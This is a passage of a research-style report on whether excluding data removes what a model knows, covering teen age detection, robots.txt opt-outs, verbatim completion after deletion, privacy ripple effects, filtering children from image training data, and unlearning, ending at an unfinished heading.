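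In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the system never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even after many days. Fowler (2026), who works for the institute that ran the tests, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week on subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot responded with remarks about what people are like at 13, but the system still classified the accounts as adult.

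The test provides little evidence of how often the system misses real teenagers, because the testers had a limited number of accounts and may not have used them at the times of day when a 13-year-old would. It does show that a chatbot can use the fact that someone is 13 while a separate system on the same account fails to act on it, so a failed age check is not evidence that the chatbot lacks knowledge about teenagers.

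An age predictor's mistakes also affect what exclusion removes, because the predictor is most likely to miss the minors who behave most like adults. The minors' chats that remain in the training data are therefore not a random sample. In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, deleting a group's most distinctive examples changed a model more than deleting the same number of its examples at random. An exclusion that misses 12% of minors might therefore remove more than 88% of what is distinctive about their chats.

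## Does opting out remove what the opted-out material said?

People who opt out identify themselves, so a developer does not have to guess who is in the excluded group, as it does with minors. Chatbot users opt out through an account setting, and website owners through a text file called robots.txt. Outside researchers can run the retrained comparison on web pages, because they are public, but not on chats.

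### How a website opts out

A compliant crawler reads a site's robots.txt file before it collects anything else. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each should not visit. An owner can keep GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, off a whole site with two lines, one that names the crawler and one that disallows every page.

A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download the pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), the internet standard for these files, says crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". The request has more legal force in the EU. Copyright law there allows text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

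In August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*). Ordinary sites opt out much less often. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites (2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*). The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of popular websites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the others.

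These figures are probably too low, because Lawenda took the sites from the records of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes an archive of web pages. Sites that block its crawler rarely appear in those records. In a random sample from the complete Slovak register, 4.30% of sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites in Common Crawl's records.

By comparing each robots.txt file with web companies' templates, Lawenda also worked out who had chosen to opt out. Default settings at hosting companies and online-shop platforms, rather than the sites' owners, produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. The 78% comes from the Czech Republic, where a single platform, Shoptet, writes the robots.txt files for thousands of shops. Unless a shopkeeper changes the setting, the file allows search engines and disallows AI training. Archived copies show that the line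 disallowing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, so Shoptet probably opted them all out in one software release. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

Most site owners leave the default opt-out setting alone, as most people do with chat settings. Opt-outs reached between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites when the platform switched them on by default, but never more than 2.1% when owners had to do it themselves.

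Robots.txt covers websites rather than people, which makes it hard to use to exclude a population. A teenager who posts on a forum cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file. If the forum's owner blocks AI crawlers, her posts stay out along with every adult's. If the owner does nothing, her posts are available even if she objects.

### Copies that a block does not reach

A new line in robots.txt affects only a crawler's later visits. Pages the crawler has already collected stay in the archives and in any training sets developers have built from them. A Czech shop that opted out in September 2026 may still have pages in a dataset from 2023.

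Common Crawl says it honours robots.txt and complies with removal requests made in good faith. But it cannot edit its archives after publication because of the format it stores them in, so removing a page is harder than not collecting it. The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and in November a spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that the journalist Alex Reisner, writing for The Atlantic, later found many Times articles still in the archives. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers.

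A developer can fix part of this by applying current opt-outs to pages collected earlier. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe doing this for a pair of openly published Swiss language models of the same name, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took the million English and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text and fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted everything from that site, including pages collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

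The team kept a site's pages when it could not find a robots.txt file, so a blog that went offline in 2020 would have stayed in the training data even though its author no longer had a site on which to post an opt-out.

Even a retroactive filter misses text republished on other sites, because it selects by web address. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much gets through this way. They applied the January 2025 opt-outs to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, then looked for documents that shared a 50-gram, a run of 50 consecutive words or word fragments, with pages from three opted-out sites. The table gives the share of all documents in the collection with such a match.

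| Opted-out site | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing the New York Times's own pages reduced the matches by only a quarter. Fan and colleagues read some of the remaining matches and found that many were Times articles on other websites. Medical Xpress, a health news site, had republished material from elsewhere, so removing its pages left the originals in place. The Stack Exchange matches are less worrying because they were mostly references to other websites.

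### Training with and without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues then trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered collection, which had 8% fewer tokens. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers call the difference in performance between the two models the data compliance gap.

Leaving out the opted-out sites made no clear difference to average scores on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5, and the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 5 points higher. Without that test, it would have been about 0.3 points behind.

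These tests were hard for such small models, though. On a multiple-choice test of common sense with five options per question, both models scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing, so the test cannot show what one of them has lost. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would be wider for larger models.

In the next experiment, the researchers started from the filtered collection, deleted everything from 1,158 news publishers as well, another 4% or so of the tokens, and trained a third model. It averaged 42.6. It also did no worse on questions about how facts had changed over time or about political claims, two subjects on which news articles should help most. Fan and colleagues think that the model learned the same facts from republished articles and other kinds of sources. This strongly supports the view that the remaining data still contains the knowledge, at least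 for facts that many people write about.

Excluding opted-out sites did weaken some of the model's knowledge. The model trained without them was worse at answering questions based on tables, lists and databases, which are common in scientific and medical documents, and at spotting statements deliberately altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help models spot such statements, but they did not test this explanation separately.

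Medicine was the clearest exception among the subjects the researchers tested. To save computing, they took models trained only on permitted data and continued training them with or without opted-out sites on a given subject. In the longer version, with 1.7 trillion tokens, adding the opted-out medical sites raised the score on questions from biomedical research papers from 61.4 to 63.0, and on questions about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding opted-out news or mathematics and science sites changed these scores much less. In the shorter version, with 100 billion tokens, the medical sites made little difference, so a model may need a lot of training before such a gap appears.

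A few large publishers carry much of the specialised medical text on the web, whereas thousands of sites repeat the news. If that explains the difference, an opt-out removes more knowledge when few other sources contain the same information. Most facts about teenagers in general are more like news because many adults write about them, and all of those adults would have to opt out for the facts to disappear.

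### What happened to the newspaper's own articles

General tests can't show whether a model has lost the contents of a particular source. Fan and colleagues therefore took 12,800 New York Times articles, gave each model the opening of an article, and compared its continuation with the original. The longest exact overlap was about 8% shorter, on average, for the model trained without opted-out sites. That model also scored slightly lower at picking an article's true continuation from several options (48.6% against 50.6%).

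They then asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in the articles. The score fell from 28.9% with the articles in the training data to 27.5% without them. Fan and colleagues conclude that complying with opt-outs makes the model lose some facts that came from the newspaper. A drop is plausible, but this one amounts to 14 questions in 1,000 and could be chance. Both scores were low because models of this size had learned few of these details even when trained on the articles, so removing the articles could lower the score only slightly. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, a larger open model tested for comparison, scored 36.4%.

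Removing 1,158 news publishers from the training data did not hurt the model's knowledge of events that many outlets had covered. The model may have lost details that only one newspaper printed, such as what a witness was wearing.

### Deleting passages and retraining from scratch

The New York Times experiment removed a source and measured the average effect. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) instead removed specific passages that a model was known to have memorized.

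Researchers trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu and took the first 50 tokens of every training document. They gave the model the first 25 and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted all these passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. Models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

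That figure is for an exact filter, which deletes a passage only where all 50 tokens match. Liu and colleagues also tried approximate filters, which delete a stretch of text if it shares a shorter run of tokens with any of the passages. The strictest one deleted text that shared a run of just five tokens, and the model retrained after that filtering completed only about 1% of the passages.

Three things explain the completions that survived:

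- **Near-duplicates.** Many websites fill a template with different names. One genealogy site has a page for each surname that asks where the family came from and what its crest looks like. Deleting the page for Ragsdale leaves the page for McSweeney, and the model only has to copy the surname from the prompt into the familiar text.
- **Short overlaps.** A page that quotes 45 of the 50 tokens gets past the exact filter. Fragments on several pages can together cover a passage that no single page contains.
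- **Predictable patterns.** A model that has learned to count in Roman numerals can continue a list of them without having seen that list.

Liu and colleagues picked surviving passages at random, searched the original training data for similar text, and found near-duplicates every time. The model did not seem to have composed any of these passages from general knowledge. As the filter became stricter, near-duplicates disappeared and patterns made up more of what was left. Models trained on entirely different data could also complete a growing share of the remaining passages, which suggests that those passages were easy to predict.

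This partly supports the view that thorough exclusion removes the knowledge. The model could mostly reproduce "deleted" text because the text was still in the training data in another form, and a more thorough filter removed nearly all of it. But the strictest filter discarded about 31% of the training tokens, compared with about 0.05% for the exact filter, because five-token runs such as "at the end of the" are so common. Filtering would not remove the patterns, since no reasonable filter would stop a model from learning to count.

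The 40% figure is not the chance that a private message survives its deletion, because Liu and colleagues selected passages that a model had already memorized. Models memorize repeated text most easily, and a message that a girl typed once and nobody copied has no near-duplicates for the model to learn from.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later repeated the exact-filter test on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model. It was one of ten experiments they ran in a single training run. They removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized passages from the training data. After training on 210 billion tokens, the model still completed 74.4% of those passages.

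The figure is probably higher because many of the passages were software licences, which programmers paste into their files with a new name and year, or standard text from sites such as Ancestry. Such text has even more near-duplicates than most web pages. The replication confirms that deleting exact copies isn't enough for repeated text, but it doesn't test how well stricter filters would work on OLMo-2.

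Near-duplicates also weakened a precaution that the Apertus team took. Their training method, a version of one called Goldfish, skips about 2% of tokens when it adjusts the model, so that the model never learns a passage without gaps. The method selects which tokens to skip using a formula based on the preceding 50 tokens, so identical copies get the same gaps but near-duplicates can get different ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the method by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. On average, the models reproduced these passages no better than ones they had never seen.

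However, the models largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that were also on the web in slightly different versions. Even a different line break can change which text the formula skips, so text skipped in one copy is included in another.

### How one person's removal affects other people

Removing some people's data can also change what the model reveals about people whose data is still there. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this with email addresses in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*. They inserted real addresses from the published emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company, into a set of Wikipedia articles, using each address once. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on those articles, prompted it with 25,000 snippets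 of web text, and searched its output for the addresses.

To imitate opt-outs, the researchers deleted every address that the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on the remaining data. The new model stopped revealing the deleted addresses but revealed others that the first model had not. The researchers deleted those too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

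Retraining alone can change which addresses a model reveals, just as it may have changed which patients were exposed in the hospital data. Borkar and colleagues checked for this by training five more models on the unchanged data. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did, so the deletions themselves seem to have had an effect.

Even before any deletions, the original fine-tuned model predicted the newly exposed addresses more easily than addresses that were never exposed. Borkar and colleagues think the most strongly memorized addresses had kept the newly exposed ones from appearing. A model can give only so many answers to a fixed set of prompts, so once the most likely address is gone, the next most likely can take its place.

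Training on new data can also make a model output data it trained on earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers saved copies of a model throughout its fine-tuning and tested each one. The model did not output some addresses soon after training on them, but did after training on other text. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. Text with similar names was usually the trigger. If a model has trained on john.mccarthy's address, later text about other Johns may be enough to make it output that address.

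Across all their runs, the researchers found 177 such addresses. When they removed text containing the same names from the later data and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of the addresses came out. Replacing the later data with a fresh random selection was less effective. In a small test with four addresses, they still came out in about 36% of the trials. The delay therefore matters less than what the model trains on in the meantime.

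Adding people had a similar effect. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them. The model trained on half revealed 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them revealed 283. Some of the increase came from addresses already in the training data. When the models chose their words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, addresses in the first tenth came out up to about 7.5 times as often once the other nine-tenths were added.

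One person's decision to opt in or out can therefore raise or lower another person's risk. If a girl opts out, a classmate whose address was nearly memorized may become slightly more exposed, and if thousands of others opt in, everyone whose data was already included may become more exposed too. The size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown. The models tested were small and trained on small datasets full of email addresses, which are unusually easy to guess because so many combine a first name and a surname. Developers can also remove addresses before training, as the Apertus team did by replacing them with a marker.

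None of this put the deleted addresses themselves back in the output. If someone opted out before training, their exact record was gone unless another copy remained.

### Wording, facts and influence

Suppose the girl keeps a blog about her swimming club. She writes that the council plans to close the pool, and a local newspaper quotes one of her sentences in an article about the closure. She then blocks AI crawlers, and a developer deletes every old copy of the blog before training its next model.

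The model loses nearly all of her wording. It might still reproduce the sentence quoted in the newspaper if enough other sites repeat it. The rest of the blog existed in only one place, so the model has nothing to copy it from.

Opting out removes fewer of the facts. The planned closure is in the newspaper and probably in the council's minutes. But if only the blog mentioned that she had been afraid of deep water until she was nine, that fact is removed with the blog. An opt-out therefore best protects what nobody else has written down, which is often what a person most wants to keep private. It does little to hide what other people have already discussed.

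The blogger's influence is harder to define. Retraining the model from scratch without her blog completely removes the blog's direct influence. But the reporter may have written the article only because of her post, in which case her post still affects the model through the newspaper. Undoing that would mean removing other people's work, and opting out doesn't obviously entitle her to that.

These differences also affect how anyone could check whether a developer kept its promise. If the model completes a sentence from her blog, it may have learned the sentence from the newspaper, so this does not prove that the developer trained on the blog. Failing to complete the sentence does not prove that the blog was excluded, since models do not retain most of their training text. The reliable evidence is the list of pages the developer trained on, which few companies publish.

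## Can an image model trained without children still depict them?

Filtering images of children out of training data removes school portraits, family snapshots and news photographs, no matter who took or posted them. It therefore excludes most of the visual data about children, while opt-outs and rules about children's accounts would leave that data in place. Researchers have trained the same image model with and without such pictures, and their experiment is the closest test so far of whether excluding a group's data removes what a model knows about the group.

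### Why Thorn wants children kept apart from adult content

Removing child sexual abuse images from an image model's training data is necessary to stop people from using the model to create more, but it may not be enough. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a guide by All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, explains that some models can combine concepts they learned from separate pictures. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult sexual content might therefore produce abuse images without having trained on any.

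The guide advises developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, to do their best to keep children out of any image, video or audio dataset that contains adult sexual content. When Thorn (2024) announced the initiative that April, nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to its broader principles. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* lists keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content among the company's specific commitments.

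Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can combine concepts they learned from separate images. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained such models on 5,000 computer-drawn shapes: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The models learned to draw small blue triangles, which were not in the training data.

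This ability to combine concepts appeared late in training and quite suddenly. Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. A model with a 50% chance of getting each one right scores 12.5%, while a model with a 90% chance scores about 73%. A model therefore seems unable to combine concepts until it has learned all of them fairly well. Concepts that were rarer in the training data took much more training to combine, which suggests that removing most examples of a concept could help even if some remain.

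Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models, which are less predictable. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image model, could draw lizards and goldfish in colours that real ones don't have. But when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead of the panda.

### Finding every picture of a child

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the effect of removing images of children from the training data, rather than sexual content, which is harder to define. They counted anyone under 18 as a child and included paintings, sculptures and pictures showing only part of a body, because a model might learn what children look like from any of these.

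They first had to find the children. They compared more than 20 automated methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, lists of words to look for in captions, and AI models that answer questions about a picture. The main test used 10,000 captioned pictures of people from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). Human annotators had found a child in 1,675 of them. The table shows the most sensitive method of each kind. A false alarm is a flagged picture that doesn't contain a child.

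| What the method examined | Children found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Checking captions as well as images helped because a caption sometimes mentions a child the image detector missed. But nearly two-thirds of the pictures flagged by the combined method showed no child. Developers who filter text face a similar trade-off between missing material they want to remove and losing harmless material.

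Creţu and colleagues then filtered two public datasets. The first, CC3M, had about 2.27 million pictures with carefully edited captions. About 160,000 of the pictures showed children. The filter removed 27% of the dataset but missed 6.1% of the pictures of children, leaving an estimated 9,800. Their share of the dataset fell from about 7% to 0.6%.

The second dataset, LAION-Face, had 34.3 million pictures chosen because they contained a face. The same filter caught only 87.3% of the pictures of children and left an estimated 519,000, about 2% of the remaining data. Another method found 92.4% of the pictures of children in a sample, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days.

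A filter that detects 94% of the pictures of children can still leave millions of them in the training data, because commercial image models train on billions of pictures. If 7% of 2 billion pictures show children, there are 140 million to remove, and a filter that misses 6.1% of them leaves about 8.5 million. Even a filter that caught 99% would leave 1.4 million. Checking every picture by hand might catch more, but it would be extremely expensive.

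### A child wearing glasses

The law and research ethics rule out testing whether a model can produce abuse images, so Creţu and colleagues used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Producing either kind of image requires a model to combine a child with something else that changes how the child looks.

For each dataset, they trained two models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered pictures. Both models had the same starting values, training procedure and random noise, and the order of the data was kept as similar as possible. This is an unusually careful retrained comparison. Human raters then judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

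The filtered models were worse at depicting a child wearing glasses, but they could still do it. On a seven-point scale, raters were about 2.4 points less confident that a picture showed such a child when it came from the filtered CC3M model instead of the unfiltered one, and about 2.1 points less confident for LAION-Face. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needed 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. Those figures imply that a single attempt succeeded a little under a quarter of the time with the filtered CC3M model and about 30% of the time with the filtered LAION-Face model.

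The children also looked much older. Among pictures that raters accepted as showing a child wearing glasses, the average apparent age rose from 7.6 to 15.0 for CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 for LAION-Face. After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and quality, the gap was at least six years in every test of the filtered models that had no further training. The true shift may be larger, because these averages leave out pictures in which the person looked like an adult.

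The filtered models could still draw a young person but had largely lost the ability to draw a young child. This fits the argument that excluding a group's data removes a model's knowledge of what is distinctive about the group, but not of what the group shares with others. A 15-year-old's face is close to an adult's, so a model trained on millions of adults doesn't have to extrapolate far to draw one. A seven-year-old has different proportions, which pictures of adults don't show.

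The filter missed some pictures of children, which may also explain the result. A detector is probably more likely to overlook a 17-year-old than a toddler, just as age predictors for chat accounts probably miss the minors who behave most like adults. If most of the missed children were teenagers, the models may have learned to draw teenagers from those pictures. The experiment can't show how much the models learned from them and how much from pictures of adults. The researchers could find out by removing the missed pictures from the smaller dataset by hand and retraining the model.

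The model's ability to depict children may also come from the part that turns the prompt into numbers. Following standard practice, Creţu and colleagues trained only the network that produces the image and took the other parts from earlier models. The part that processes the prompt had therefore already learned something about the word "child" from other data.

### What a cleaner exclusion does

To simulate a filter that misses no pictures, Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. The model could not draw it from its name or from any of 20 descriptions, which supports the view that thorough exclusion removes knowledge. But later training can restore a concept even after perfect filtering, so the researchers conclude that filtering gives no protection once a model's weights are public.

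A cartoon character is much easier to exclude than children, because its design is unique and nobody could have drawn it before it existed. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. In one experiment they kept 131 classes, nearly all of them dogs and their wild relatives, and excluded the other 869. They trained models of two designs and checked the images with a classifier. When asked for an excluded object, such as a garbage truck, the models trained without those classes produced it at most 2% of the time, compared with 56% to 67% for models trained on all the classes.

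Pictures of dogs contain little information about garbage trucks, so that result is not surprising. A second experiment, which kept 150 randomly chosen classes, is closer to the case of children. Its training data included golden retrievers, for example, but not Labradors. The models still produced the excluded classes only 1% to 4% of the time, even though the data included closely related classes. But the classifier was strict, and would probably not count a dog halfway between the two breeds as a Labrador. The models had also become worse at drawing the classes they kept, which they got right only 25% to 55% of the time.

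Checking for a particular dog breed tests whether a model can reproduce what distinguishes that breed, and the same models would have scored far higher if any dog had counted. Creţu and colleagues' raters only had to decide whether someone looked under 18, so a model could succeed by drawing an older teenager. The filtered models would probably have scored much lower if the images had to show a seven-year-old.

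Sundara Rajan and colleagues also ran a test on CC12M, a web dataset about five times the size of the CC3M collection that Creţu and colleagues used. They excluded 11 categories at once, including children, weapons, famous characters, dogs and denim. An AI model found at least one of these in about 38% of the pictures. The model trained without these categories produced something from them 5.87% of the time when asked to, compared with 56.42% for the model trained on everything. It also scored lower than that model at following other prompts, with 79.3 against 84.2 on one test and 4.79 against 5.59 on another.

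These are averages over all 11 categories, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues give no separate figure for children. If the success rate for children was lower than Creţu and colleagues found, part of the reason could be that the AI judge had instructions to reject malformed or ambiguous pictures. A model with a low success rate per picture can also still succeed over repeated attempts. At a rate of 5.87%, there is roughly an even chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

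The study aimed to find an alternative to exclusion, using a method that resembles knowledge localization in language models. The method recovered some of the quality lost through exclusion, but the resulting model produced restricted content 13.29% of the time, more than twice as often as the model trained without that content. At least by this measure, a developer whose main aim is to suppress a category would do better to exclude it.

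### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the parents, toys and classrooms that often appear in them. Creţu and colleagues looked for side effects by asking each model for 50 pictures of a "playground", a "woman" and a "mother".

Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate for the model trained on LAION-Face but not for the one trained on CC3M. The likely reason is that every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in a playground belong to children, so the filter would have removed nearly all its pictures of playgrounds. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

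Women were no harder to generate after filtering, and mothers were sometimes easier, perhaps because the remaining training pictures of mothers were simpler without children in them. But raters thought the mothers from both filtered models looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more pictures of women and mothers that looked like paintings or other artwork. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

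More precise filters solved only some of these problems. Creţu and colleagues trained two more models using filters that raised fewer false alarms but also caught slightly fewer children. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like artwork. With CC3M, however, playgrounds became harder to generate and mothers looked more like artwork, which hadn't happened with the original filter. Some side effects therefore come from removing children, even when the filter is more precise.

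A standard measure of overall image quality changed significantly in only two of the comparisons, because it averages over many subjects. A developer who looked only at that measure could conclude that the exclusion had not made the model worse.

Filtering can also reduce the data about a group that nobody meant to exclude. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that removing violent and sexual images from the training data made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. A model trained on unfiltered data already generated more men than women when asked for "a ceo", and a model trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. OpenAI suggests that women appeared in sexual contexts more often than men in the original data, and that its classifiers may also have been biased.

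OpenAI largely corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed most often. If a picture was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, it counted four times in training. This brought the changes in the frequency of both words to about 1%. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its filters for the next model, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

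Reweighting might also help with the side effects of excluding children. For example, a developer could give extra weight to the remaining pictures of empty playgrounds. But reweighting needs some examples, and a perfect filter would remove every picture of a mother holding her baby. A model trained without children can still learn what women look like, but it will learn less about how pictures show that a woman is a mother.

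### Removing people altogether

The strongest evidence that exclusion can work on people comes from an older model and a much broader filter. Before releasing one of the OpenAI image models described in *GLIDE* (2021), Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues removed pictures of people, along with some violent pictures and hate symbols, from a training set of several hundred million images. They then tried to make the released model draw people, using prompts written to expose its weaknesses, and never got a recognisable human.

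They had built the people filter from several thousand hand-labelled pictures and set it to miss less than 1% of those with people. A check on 1,024 further pictures found no misses, but that sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of a few in a thousand, so many pictures of people could still have been in the training data. If so, there were too few for the model to learn from, which suggests that exclusion can succeed without being perfect. Creţu and colleagues also acknowledge that a better child detector might remove enough pictures to stop a model from depicting children, even if it missed some.

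A model trained without images of children can still extrapolate from images of adults, who have the same features in different proportions. The GLIDE model had nothing close to a human to extrapolate from, since its training data contained no people and the filter also aimed to remove human-like objects.

The GLIDE test was less rigorous than the glasses test, however. The GLIDE team did not report a success rate from independent raters. Their unfiltered model of the same size was trained on different data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of removing people. The released model had only 300 million parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from any pictures of people that remained. When the team combined the released model with another model trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some face-like objects, so a system can regain part of an excluded concept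 from a component trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered model is also of little use for advertising, storybooks or most other illustration because it cannot draw people. Creţu and colleagues describe it as far less general than any existing commercial or open model. It was worse than the unfiltered model even at drawing a recycling symbol and an orange triangle, which the filters had not targeted. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset.

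Creţu and colleagues are cautious about how far their results apply. Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for abuse material, and because the test pictures centred on faces, the results are weak evidence about a model's ability to depict bodies or poses. The researchers lacked the resources to train on billions of pictures, and the model design they used dates from 2022. They expect filtering to affect newer designs similarly but to work less well on larger datasets, because a filter with the same detection rate would miss more pictures of children.

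That expectation does not necessarily conflict with the finding that filtering did more damage to larger language models. Those experiments increased the size of the model, while Creţu and colleagues are talking about the amount of data. A commercial image model would be larger in both respects, and nobody has published a comparison of retrained models at that scale. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also add safeguards that this study did not test, such as checks on prompts and finished pictures.

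The GLIDE model trained without images of people could not draw a recognisable girl, but it still learned a stereotype about what girls like. When asked for "toys for girls", it produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than when asked for "toys for boys". The filter had left images of toys in the training data, and some of their captions presumably described the toys as being for girls.

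## Can erased facts about people be worked out from the facts left behind?

Filtering the training data doesn't help once a model has been trained. If a woman asks a company to remove facts about her from its chatbot, the company can retrain it from scratch without those facts or try to make it unlearn them. Retraining gives the better guarantee, because data that was never in the training set cannot have influenced the model. But the company has to pay for the whole training run again, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that many thousands of people might make such requests. A company could collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, though each person would then wait longer.

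A developer can also set up training so that a later deletion requires only partial retraining. This keeps the guarantee, but the setup has to come before training, so it cannot help with a chatbot already trained in the ordinary way.

### How developers make a model forget

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the finished model instead. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains the data or facts to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains examples of what the model should keep. There are three main families of methods:

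- **Raising the loss on the forget set.** Training normally makes the correct text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite for the forget set, but it can easily damage the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization is a gentler version that discourages the model from drifting too far from the original.
- **Training towards substitute answers.** The developer trains the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know" or with generic text.
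- **Editing internal representations.** The developer pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes text from the forget set, and keeps the activity unchanged for the retain set.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* warns that a model can learn to reply "I don't know" without losing the original knowledge. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which makes unwanted outputs less likely. They class most unlearning methods for chatbots as suppression. If a law required a company to remove someone's data from a model, suppression might not be enough.

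Removing information from training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't output it, since a retrained model can still infer facts about a person from data on similar people. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Some personal photographs in its training data showed the character, and the model can still generate him.

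### Ann, Bea and Carl

Suppose a chatbot must forget that Ann is Bea's mother. It still has two other facts: Ann is Carl's mother, and Bea is Carl's full sister. Full siblings have the same mother, so anyone who gets those two facts from the chatbot can work out the erased one.

The developer can prevent this by removing one more fact, but each choice has a cost:

- If the chatbot forgets that Ann is Carl's mother, it can no longer answer a question about Carl, who never asked it to forget anything.
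- If it forgets that Bea is Carl's full sister, Carl keeps his mother but the chatbot no longer connects the two siblings. It must also forget the same fact in reverse, that Carl is Bea's full brother.

In principle the developer could instead remove the rule that full siblings share a mother, but the chatbot would then reason badly about every family.

The developer may have to remove more facts when a family is larger. Suppose Bea has another full brother, Dan, and the chatbot knows that Ann is his mother too. The developer now has to remove at least two facts. Removing Ann's links to both sons would work, and so would removing Bea's links to both brothers. But removing Ann's link to Carl and Bea's link to Dan would fail if the chatbot knows that Carl and Dan are full brothers, because it could still connect Ann to Bea through Dan and Carl.

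Other facts make the erased one likely without proving it. If one of the facts left behind is that Ann is married to Bea's father, Ann is probably Bea's mother, but she could be her stepmother.

### Erasing one family relationship

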